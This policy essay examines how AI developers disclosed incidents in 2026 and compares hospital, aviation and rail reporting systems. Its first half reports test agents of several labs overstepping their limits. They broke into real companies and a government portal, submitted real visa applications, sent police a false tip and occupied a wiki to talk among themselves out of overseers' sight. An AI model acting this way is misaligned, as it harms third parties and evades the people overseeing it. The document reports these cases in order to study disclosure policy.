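OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited METR to thirty verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used. METR said that the text notes any other removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

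METR's staff said they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had influenced their judgment in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's permission has a similar reason to soften a report.

The arrangement still produced more information than OpenAI published alone. METR explained, for instance, that the agents were instructed to use only the intended method, which partly fills the gap Forlini noticed. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out problems with the data, and it gave them a much fuller set of records the second time. METR wants outside experts to have more access, including permission to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

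OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, but it isn't clear whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable, while Fischer and Presta doubt that it is.

### Later disclosures

Ten days after its technical report, OpenAI confirmed another incident. For about two months starting in the spring, its agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki and posted roughly 18,000 messages there to communicate with one another. TNW reported that outside researchers found the activity and that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before disclosing it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on September 7 that the European Commission had received an incident report but would not say when.

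The break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, happened in June. OpenAI told the government in September. Fischer and Presta write that the company had waited so that it could finish its internal investigation first.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

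*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases between July 30 and September 9. It judged that the models had been reckless and discounted evidence that their targets were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

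On October 9, Anthropic published another set of incidents involving real websites. According to Hoefer, one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

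OpenAI began publishing a list of its incidents, which contained 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected | When it told the public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face, on July 16 |
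| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, for two months | Weeks before September 5 | – | September 5 | Outside researchers |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | About August | September | September | – |
| Three companies (Google) | – | – | – | September, after nearly two months | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | – | By October 9 | October 9 | Anthropic |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 | Anthropic |

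A legal deadline would shorten only some of these delays. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before it told anyone in Australia, so a 72-hour rule would have helped. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the false tip. A deadline that starts on discovery would not shorten that kind of delay, and could even give a company a reason to look less hard for incidents.

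### Whether one disclosure led to others

Matias and Zhang say that over the summer, news of OpenAI's breach led developers to find similar incidents elsewhere. Their account is the best argument that publication helps other companies learn, and the order of events fits it. Anthropic began disclosing its cases nine days after OpenAI's statement. Meta followed in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google in September.

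However, the dates cannot prove the connection, because they show when companies disclosed incidents, not when or why they looked for them. Journalists had also started asking every developer, including Google, about escaped agents. Several companies were testing much more capable models around the same time, so a cluster of incidents might have come to light anyway.

OpenAI's records are more direct evidence that searching turns up incidents. After the breach, the company reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found cases it had not understood before, including a few accounts its agents had used during other tests. But OpenAI had to investigate the breach whether or not it published anything, so this does not show that publicity caused the search.

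If OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their logs, it might have done so even without the company's name. Hugging Face's first post offers a comparison, because it described the attack without naming the company responsible. OpenAI read that post and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer, apparently not suspecting its own agents.

The post lacked the cause as well as the developer's name, so the missing name may not be why it didn't prompt anyone to look. Hugging Face thought that somebody had deliberately used an AI system to attack it, and speculated about whether the model was commercial or downloadable. Nothing in the post would have led a developer to check its own tests. A de-identified report saying that a developer's test agents had escaped and attacked a real company would have given other developers a reason to check, even without OpenAI's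 name. Nobody published such a report, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether it would have worked as well as a named one.

Naming OpenAI also meant that developers could ask it questions and journalists could ask its competitors whether the same thing had happened to them. A company may find it harder to ignore a warning about a rival it knows than one about "a developer".

### How much the companies chose

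The 2026 disclosures support Fischer and Presta's claim that companies decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and what METR could quote. It told Australia only after finishing its own investigation, but told the public about the Hugging Face incident within a day, when its investigation had barely begun. Google did not report until a newspaper asked.

A company can't always choose whether an incident becomes known. Outsiders uncovered the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki takeover, and a newspaper was already pursuing the Gemini case. Once others know about an incident, the company can mostly choose only how fully to explain it. Anthropic had more freedom over the visa applications, because the State Department had not processed them and they might never have attracted attention. Anthropic reported them to the government itself.

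That example is evidence that companies sometimes disclose incidents without being forced to. It does not show how often they stay silent, because these accounts leave out any incident that nobody outside the company noticed and the company never disclosed. The public record therefore probably overrepresents incidents with an outside victim relative to near misses.

Companies can also disclose an incident to one audience and not another. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but had no official account of what OpenAI had done to fix the problem.

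### What happened to the companies afterwards

Disclosure brought criticism, much of it about delay. OpenAI apologized to Australia for disclosing the Medicare breach too late. The prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Philadelphia's police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip. If companies expect more blame for reporting late than for having an incident at all, they have a reason to report promptly anything that will come out anyway, but much less reason to report something that nobody else is likely to find.

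Candor also led to unfavorable coverage. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Axios ran *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a headline based on the company's own admissions. A vaguer report would have given journalists less material, although Forlini's article shows that they also notice omissions.

The EU responded by investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In the United States, two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that the draft was dated July 13, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything in public, so the sponsors had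 the idea before the disclosure gave them an example. The bill's reporting rules would exclude events during structured testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

Legal penalties look less likely. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an AI system acts on its own. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defense, and the two companies continued to investigate the breach together.

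OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on July 25 and accepted slower research while it tightened security. But it had started shutting down the tests on July 20, the day before its public statement, so the breach itself explains at least part of this response.

No published data show whether any of these companies lost customers, investors or staff because they disclosed an incident. The visible signs do not suggest a collapse in business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, committing them to new controls and audits. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, the same month it disclosed the visa applications. Nobody knows how these companies would have fared if they had not disclosed the incidents, or whether a smaller developer could have withstood the same publicity as easily.

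## Candor: whether hospitals report less when they will be named

A company is most free to choose whether to report an incident when nobody outside the company has noticed it. Hospitals have faced that choice for decades, and American states have tried both publishing hospitals' names and keeping them confidential.

### When reporting is the cheaper choice

Suppose Alder's engineers discover a second break-in, which the victim has not noticed. Reporting it will cost Alder some reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. But discovery costs more than reporting would have, because Alder then has to answer for hiding the break-in as well as for causing it. A company that weighs only its own costs will report if

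*cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of discovery*

Suppose Alder would lose 30 by reporting an incident (20 from damage to its reputation and 10 from legal exposure) and 60 if it stayed silent and the incident was discovered. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, the average loss from silence is 18, so Alder stays silent. If the chance is 0.6, the average loss is 36, so Alder reports. The two choices lead to the same average loss when the chance is 0.5 (30 divided by 60).

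| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, chance of discovery 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | Silence |
| Named report, chance 0.6 | 30 | 0.6 × 60 = 36 | Reporting |
| Confidential report, chance 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | Reporting |
| Named report, chance 0.3, fine of 50 for silence | 30 | 0.3 × 110 = 33 | Reporting |
| Confidential report of a near miss, chance 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | Silence |
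| The same near miss, with the report also kept out of court | 0 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | Reporting |

Confidentiality reduces what Alder expects to lose by reporting. If the authority keeps Alder's name from the public, Alder expects to lose only the 10 from legal exposure, which is less than the 18 it expects to lose by staying silent. The advantage is smaller in practice, because a journalist might still uncover the break-in after Alder has reported it. If Alder would then lose the 20 in reputation, its expected loss from a confidential report is 10 plus 0.3 × 20, or 16. When the chance of discovery is 0.6, Alder would report even under its own name, so confidentiality produces no extra report and only keeps the name from the public.

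Penalties for staying silent make it worse to be found out. When the chance of discovery is 0.3, a fine of 50 is enough to make Alder report under its own name. An authority that inspects logs or takes tips from employees might also raise that chance to 0.6, and Alder would then report without a fine or confidentiality.

Alder has less reason to report a near miss. If the agent only tried a password and failed, the chance of discovery might be 0.05. Silence would then cost Alder 3 on average, while even a confidential report would cost 10. Alder would report the failed login under its own name only if the fine for not reporting exceeded 540. A rule that also kept the confidential report out of court would remove the cost of 10, which would give Alder a slight reason to report.

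Anthropic's report of the visa applications suggests that companies do not always calculate this coldly. The calculation still helps show whether a rule could change a decision.

### Whether to look for incidents

In the table, the fine of 50 makes reporting a break-in cheaper for Alder than hiding it. But suppose the fine applies only if Alder knew about the break-in. Alder's cheapest option is then to leave its logs unread, because it can't be fined for hiding a break-in it doesn't know about. A break-in would cost it 18 on average, compared with at least 30, plus its engineers' time, if they read the logs and Alder followed the law.

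Alder still has a reason to look for faults, because repairing one could prevent a worse incident later. Under named publication, that benefit must exceed 12 plus the cost of the search. If the report is confidential and costs 10, looking costs 8 less than not looking, before counting the cost of the search or the benefit of the repair. An authority could also fine companies for keeping poor logs or not reading them, which would raise the cost of ignorance without lowering the cost of reporting.

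If naming companies made them search less for incidents, a regulator would not notice just by counting the reports it received or by checking whether companies had reported the incidents in their own records.

### The two-track proposal of 1999

In *To Err Is Human* (1999), the Institute of Medicine, an American body that advises on health policy, proposed dividing hospital reports by severity. States would require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, and the public would have access to the information. Reports of near misses and minor injuries would go to separate voluntary systems, which would keep them confidential and out of court.

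This division fits the calculation above. A death leaves a medical record and usually a family with questions, so a hospital that hides its mistake runs a real risk of being found out, and naming hospitals should deter relatively few reports. But if a nurse notices a wrong dose before giving it to the patient, almost nobody outside the ward will hear about it, so the state has to give hospitals little reason to avoid reporting such errors.

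Congress put only the confidential half into national law, through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department, explains how the Act works. A hospital may send reports to a patient safety organization, an outside body that analyzes them and advises the hospital. Regulators and health insurers cannot be patient safety organizations. The Act makes the material confidential and legally privileged, so with limited exceptions nobody can demand it for a lawsuit. The privilege does not cover medical records or other original documents, so patients can still use those to prove what happened.

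Congress left public reporting to the states, and few adopted it. In 2015, 28 states tracked serious events in hospitals, but only Minnesota, New Hampshire and Colorado published them by facility, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Health department report measures adverse health care events*.

### What legal protection achieved

The Act offered roughly the arrangement in the last row of the table, and many hospitals accepted. By 2019, more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. One organization told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 event reports a year. Nobody knows how many of these reports hospitals would have written without the privilege, but the program shows that hospitals will give a lot of information to a body that can't punish them.

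Patient safety organizations may pass their data to a national network of databases, where a contractor removes identifying details before any government agency sees them. In 2022, only 3 of the 44 organizations that said they worked with hospitals did so. The inspector general gives two main reasons. First, converting the data is expensive and brings the organizations little benefit, partly because the network publishes mostly broad trends that hospitals find of limited use. Second, hospitals distrust the promise of confidentiality. Some fear that the health department will punish them for what they share, although the department has no access to the identifiable reports.

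State courts have added to the distrust by interpreting the privilege differently. Uncertainty about the legal protections was a challenge for about a quarter of the hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization in 2019. Some hospitals avoid the program altogether because they expect a court to set the privilege aside. Hospitals act on the legal risk they expect, so a protection that their lawyers do not trust does little to encourage reporting.

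A patient advocacy group raised the opposite concern with the inspector general, that hospitals may be sending events to a patient safety organization solely to keep them from patients and their families. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. The review is based on a survey of patient safety organizations and interviews with four hospitals, a few experts and five of the organizations, so it is more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring them.

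### What hospital leaders said about naming

For *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Weissman, Annas and colleagues interviewed executives at 203 hospitals in 2002 and 2003 about public reporting. They chose six states with three kinds of rules, which HealthDay listed. Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and could make some of the information public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential. Georgia and Texas did not require reports.

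Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* reports that more than two-thirds of the executives said compulsory reporting without confidentiality discourages staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital. About three-quarters or more expected such reporting to encourage lawsuits and to have no effect on patient safety or harm it. Leaders in states with confidential systems were also more likely to say they would report certain incidents than leaders in states with public systems.

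The difference between the states is the survey's most direct evidence that naming reduces candor. However, this evidence is only what executives said they would do, and executives who oppose publication have a reason to say that it discourages reporting. The comparison also includes only two states with public reporting and two with confidential reporting, and the two pairs may have differed in their hospitals, courts and regulators.

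More than 90% of the executives said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. The sample included states with public systems, so the prospect of publicity did not stop most leaders from saying they would report serious injuries. Their answers support the Institute of Medicine's decision to treat serious harm and lesser events differently.

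Executives in states that already required reports were more supportive of nonconfidential reporting than executives elsewhere, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. They may have found publication less damaging than they feared, or states may pass such laws where hospitals object less. Even in the states that required reports, 51% of executives thought the state should never release information about an error to the affected patient, and only 16% thought the patient should always receive it.

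### What hospitals recorded and reported

The inspector general checked hospitals' reporting using a method that did not rely on them to disclose harm. Reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, and looked for harm caused by their care. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded and reported each event. They did this for patients in hospital in October 2008 and again for patients discharged in October 2018.

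| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Share of patients whom care had harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Share of harm events in the hospitals' own systems | 14% | At least 35% |
| Events that state rules required hospitals to report | 35 | 8 (counting only events the hospitals had recorded) |
| Of these, events reported to the state | 3 | 1 |

HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) found that hospitals in the first sample failed to report 32 of the 35 events that state rules covered, including six that contributed to a patient's death. But only one of the 32 appeared in a hospital's internal reporting system, and the hospitals had no record that their staff had recognized the other 31. The inspector general concluded that events went unreported mostly because hospitals failed to identify them,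 and seldom because hospitals neglected to report harm they knew about.

Staff who "failed to identify" an event may still have seen the patient get worse. Some patients needed life-sustaining treatment, so doctors and nurses clearly knew that something was wrong, but they did not classify it as an event. Administrators explained that staff often regarded such harm as an expected side effect of treatment. OpenAI's staff made a somewhat similar judgment when they let the hacking test continue after the alarm of June 27.

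This finding weakens a simple version of the case for confidentiality. If 31 of the 32 missing reports concerned events that the hospital had never recorded, confidentiality when a report is filed could not have produced them. It might help earlier, if staff feel freer to call something an error when the hospital won't be named for it. The medical records could not show whether staff failed to see an error or preferred not to call it one.

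Hospitals recorded more of the harm they caused in 2018 than they had ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that 49% of events were missing from their systems, down from 86%. The status of another 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they said that 18% were events they did not record as standard practice. The inspector general blamed narrow definitions of harm for many of the gaps and recommended that federal agencies agree on a common definition.

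A second document from the same inquiry asked what hospitals did with events that they had recorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced 94 such events, of which federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15. Hospitals reported 5. They did better with the federal agency that runs Medicare, which can cut a hospital's payments if it does not report certain infections, and reported 4 of 9 events there. They reported only 1 of 8 to the states. (Two events belonged in both groups.)

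The seven events that hospitals did not report to their states included two deaths and two permanent injuries. The hospitals knew about all seven, because each one was in the hospital's own system. The inspector general thought confusion about the rules had probably contributed. In one case, staff thought a patient had arrived with an infection, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days later. Some hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and the inspector general counted those events as unreported.

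In 2002 and 2003, hospital leaders said they would nearly always report serious injuries, but the results from 2018 look very different. The comparison is rough because the leaders were considering hypothetical cases and knew all the facts, while in a real hospital someone has to connect a patient's decline with the right item in a state's rules. Eight events are also too few to establish a national rate. Still, surveys of intentions appear to be a poor guide to how many reports an authority will receive, even from organizations that mean to comply.

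Neither inquiry compared states that name hospitals with states that keep reports confidential. The first sample included no reportable event in Minnesota, and the second had only eight events across all the states. The inspector general's work shows that hospitals report little under mandatory rules, but it cannot show how much of this is due to fear of publicity.

### Minnesota and Pennsylvania

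Minnesota has named hospitals in its yearly reports for more than two decades, while Pennsylvania has kept the names confidential. Minnesota receives far fewer reports from hospitals than Pennsylvania does, as we would expect if naming made hospitals report less.

| | Minnesota | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Events hospitals must report | 29 listed types, many only if they cause death or serious injury | Any event that injures a patient unexpectedly and requires extra care, or could have injured a patient |
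| Deadline | 15 working days after discovery | 24 hours after confirming a serious event |
| Reports in the latest year | 589 | 326,672 |
| Reports per 1,000 days of hospital care | About 0.1 (2024) | 32.0 (2025) |
| What the public sees | Events at each named facility; causes in aggregate | Totals, trends and safety advice, without hospitals' names |
| Consequence of not reporting | The state may impose sanctions | Fine of up to $1,000 a day for serious events |

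Hospitals in Pennsylvania reported about 300 times as many events per patient day as hospitals in Minnesota. Minnesota's rate is an estimate based on 624 events in 2024 and the roughly six million days that patients spent in the state's hospitals that year. The figures come from the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) and Kepner and Jones's *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (2026).

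Almost all of that difference comes from what the two states count. In Pennsylvania, 96% of reports describe events that did not injure the patient (legally termed "incidents"), most of which fall outside Minnesota's list. Counting only serious events, Pennsylvania's rate falls to about 1.3 per 1,000 days of care, still roughly twelve times Minnesota's. More than half of those serious events were complications of a procedure, treatment or test. Pennsylvania counts a complication whenever it causes an unexpected injury that needs further care, while Minnesota counts errors such as operating on the wrong body part, losing an irreplaceable tissue sample, or seriously injuring a patient by giving the wrong drug.

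Naming might account for some of the remaining twelvefold difference, but nobody could measure its effect from these figures. To measure it, an analyst would have to work out which of Pennsylvania's roughly 13,000 serious events Minnesota's law would also cover. Kepner and Jones warn that even year-to-year changes within Pennsylvania may reflect differences in how hospitals report.

Minnesota hospitals report serious events even though the state will name them. Between October 2024 and December 2025, they and the state's surgical centers reported 26 deaths and 309 serious injuries. By 2023, the yearly total of reported events had risen more than 66% above its pre-pandemic level, with the naming rule in force throughout. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Reported adverse health events see slight increase in 2024* (2025) attributes part of the high total to longer hospital stays and more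 operations. These totals can't show how many deaths and injuries the facilities left out.

The inspector general's first sample is a small test of how fully Pennsylvania hospitals report, since more than half of its 35 reportable events occurred there. Those hospitals had reported about one in seven of their events, while hospitals in the other states had reported none. The three reported events all involved temporary harm: an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure ulcer. Most of the reportable harm in Pennsylvania therefore went unreported despite confidentiality, a 24-hour deadline and daily fines. The sample dates from four years after the state's system began, and its hospitals may have improved since.

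### What else differs between the two states

Minnesota combines naming, which exposes hospitals to reputational harm, with protections that reduce the other risks of reporting. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Commissioner Duties and Responsibilities*, the state's yearly report must describe events "by institution", but it covers causes and fixes only in aggregate. Minnesota Statutes' *Facility Requirements to Report, Analyze, and Correct* keeps the hospital's own report and root-cause analysis from the public, and hospitals must leave out the names of patients and staff. For most types of event, a hospital that reports on time also avoids some other state investigations, which is a form of safe harbor.

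Pennsylvania keeps hospitals' incident reports confidential from the public, but regulators and patients still learn about serious events. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002) requires hospitals to report serious events to the health department, which can use the reports in licensing decisions. Harmless incidents go only to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent agency that analyzes them for lessons. A hospital must also write to the patient within seven days of discovering a serious event. The letter makes it more likely that a lawyer or journalist will hear about the event, so the hospital gains less by leaving it out of its report to the state.

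Pennsylvania also bars courts from using the reports, on certain conditions. A hospital's analysis has to arise from matters that its patient safety committee or governing board reviewed. The law firm Post & Schell described a case in which a patient died after surgery and the hospital's quality director wrote a root-cause analysis. The director sent it to the Patient Safety Authority but never to the hospital's committee or board. The hospital refused to hand it over in the lawsuit, but the protection did not apply. A hospital that hears about such a case may put less in its next analysis, even though the state's naming policy has not changed.

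Minnesota and Pennsylvania both rely on hospitals to recognize which events they must report, and the rules leave room for judgment. The Minnesota Hospital Association's *Recommendations and Guidance for Application of the Adverse Health Event Definitions* (2026) gives hospitals advice on unclear cases from a committee of their own association. Pennsylvania publishes official guidance and a decision tree for the same purpose. A hospital that fears publicity can favor the narrower reading of a definition without lying, and an outsider could detect this only by examining the borderline cases one by one.

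The two states therefore differ in what they count, how fast hospitals must report, who else learns of the event, and what happens to a hospital that reports or fails to report. Any of these differences could change the number of reports. The ideal test of naming would have reviewers check patients' records before and after a state began or stopped publishing names while keeping its other rules the same. The surveys and inspections of American hospitals include no such test, so they neither confirm nor rule out the executives' warning that hospitals report less when they will be named. They give more support to clear definitions and active searching for events than to any particular rule on names.

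### England's published reporting rates

For more than a decade, England's National Health Service (NHS) published the rate at which each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) reported patient-safety incidents to a national database, alongside the trust's name. The rates covered harmless incidents as well as harmful ones. The NHS did not publish the hospitals' accounts of individual cases with these figures.

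Officials told readers that a high reporting rate usually indicated a good safety culture, because it suggested that staff noticed problems and felt able to report them. A low rate could mean that a trust was missing incidents. If readers interpret rates this way, reporting another harmless incident may improve a trust's reputation. In Alder's calculation, the reputational loss of 20 would become a small gain, so Alder might report a failed login even if nobody else could discover it.

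American officials have treated rising counts as both good and bad news. When reports in Pennsylvania rose by 9.5% in 2024, the director of the Patient Safety Authority called the increase gratifying, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. In the same year, Minnesota's health department described a rise of 14 events as an increase in "preventable errors". Both interpretations fit the data, since Pennsylvania mostly counts events that hurt nobody, while Minnesota counts mistakes that should hardly ever happen. A Minnesota hospital therefore cannot expect praise for reporting more events.

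Under the English approach, a trust can raise its rate by encouraging staff to file many trivial reports, and the published rate does not show whether it has also reported its worst mistakes. Reported serious events in Pennsylvania rose by 7.3% in the year that pleased its director, but a patient can't tell from the total alone whether hospitals had become more honest or more dangerous. England's experience shows that trusts can be named without being punished for reporting. But England published rates for all its trusts, so there is no unnamed group to compare them with, and it is unclear how many additional incidents they reported because they were named.

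## Confidential reporting in aviation and rail

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which people often propose as a model for AI, has published more than 200,000 accounts of individual incidents without naming the people who reported them. England's health service, by contrast, published hospital trusts' names with their reporting rates, without accounts of individual cases.

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on December 1, 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning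 Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's license, agreed to fund a national reporting system. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run the system because it expected people to distrust one run by the agency that punishes them.

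### How NASA handles a pilot's report

CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes how Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, strayed into restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing dangerous happened, but Accascina reported the mistake to NASA because another pilot could make it in worse conditions.

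NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report like this:

1. The pilot sends NASA a form, online or by post.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organization that can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
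4. An analyst may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and address, which the pilot can use as proof of filing.
5. For reports that analysts select for fuller study, NASA adds a de-identified account to a public database. It destroys the originals.

NASA knows who filed a report only while working on it. Anyone can search the database or read the monthly newsletter, which reprints instructive cases.

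A pilot who files also gains limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
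- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

Filing therefore protects the pilot in case somebody else noticed the mistake. A pilot can end up better off by reporting, whereas in the earlier comparison a confidential report could at best leave Alder no worse off.

### What the reports reveal

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total, and NASA said it usually received more than 10,000 a month. In February, however, it received 8,846 reports, and NASA issued 36 alerts.

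One alert in 2023 concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the markings met official standards but could be hard to make out in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge an "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use. An inspection for compliance alone would not have caught the problem. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts, one of them for controllers, showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. Fixing these problems did not require knowing which pilot or airline had been confused.

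NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The FAA warns that many incidents go unreported and that some reporters may play down their own fault, so a rise in reports does not show that flying has become more dangerous. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but it credits the reports with helping to shape several safety rules, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

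### Why most railroads stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, began a trial of a similar system, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in 2007. Workers use it to report events such as a train crew missing a temporary speed limit. NASA again receives the reports and removes identifying details. It then sends each report to a team of managers, union representatives and a federal inspector at the railroad. The team looks for the cause and recommends fixes.

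A worker who qualifies is safe from employer discipline and federal penalties, and the railroad is generally safe from federal penalties too. Injuries, serious accidents, sabotage and incidents involving drugs or alcohol do not qualify.

Pilots can report to NASA whether or not their airline approves, but railroad workers can use the close-call system only if their employer has joined it. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined as of August 2022. Those 23 railroads employed about 23% of eligible workers.

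The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants on August 24, 2026, up from 18 in 2022 if six small railroads under one agreement are counted as one. The original 2022 figure was higher than 21 because it counted those six separately.

None of the largest freight railroads, which employ most of the industry's workers, took part in confidential reporting in 2022. They all promised to join in March 2023, weeks after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. By August 2026 only Norfolk Southern was listed as taking part, and only with a pilot program. The train drivers' union BLET accuses the others of breaking their promise. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require the largest freight railroads to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

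Railroads that had left gave GAO several reasons. One large freight railroad said that the system duplicated its own and created extra paperwork. A former participant had seen no apparent fall in close calls, and two small railroads withdrew in 2022 after changes in management. GAO also asked railroads outside the system, including some of those that had left, why they did not take part:

| Reason | Railroads giving it, out of 14 |
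|---|---|
| They already had a similar internal system | 10 |
| They objected to limits on disciplining workers | 6 |
| Reports took too long to reach them | 5 |
| They doubted the system's confidentiality | 5 |

The third and fourth complaints conflict because NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to make the worker harder to identify. One small railroad thought colleagues could still work out who had filed a report because it had so few employees and incidents. A large railroad worried that the federal inspector on the review team might use the team's discussions against the company. Officials knew of no breach of confidentiality.

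Even when railroads join a confidential reporting program, workers may write very little. One report read only, "I was speeding." NASA needed to follow up on 73% of reports in the year before March 2022, and its calls succeeded in 60% of those cases. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that after nine months, workers at one large freight railroad still distrusted the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline.

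The evaluation also found that lessons were not shared widely. A team at one terminal replaced outdated terminology that had caused a safety problem. Its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they did not recommend the change elsewhere. The lesson spread less widely than United's 1974 warning, which was not shared outside the company.

### Whether the model fits AI developers

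Pilots report as individuals, while the AI laws expect reports from companies. At Alder, the closest match to a pilot would be the engineer who read the logs. If that engineer could write to an outside body without Alder's consent, the report would not go through Alder's lawyers first. But Alder might guess who wrote it and fire the engineer, so the system would need to ban retaliation, much like the railroads' protection from discipline. If participation also required Alder's consent, the railroads' experience suggests that Alder might refuse.

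The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it would otherwise punish some of the mistakes they report. California has less to offer Alder because it can fine a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not merely for having one. Alder most fears lawsuits and lost customers. A legislature could keep reports out of court, as Congress did for hospitals, but no authority can stop customers from leaving if they learn of an incident.

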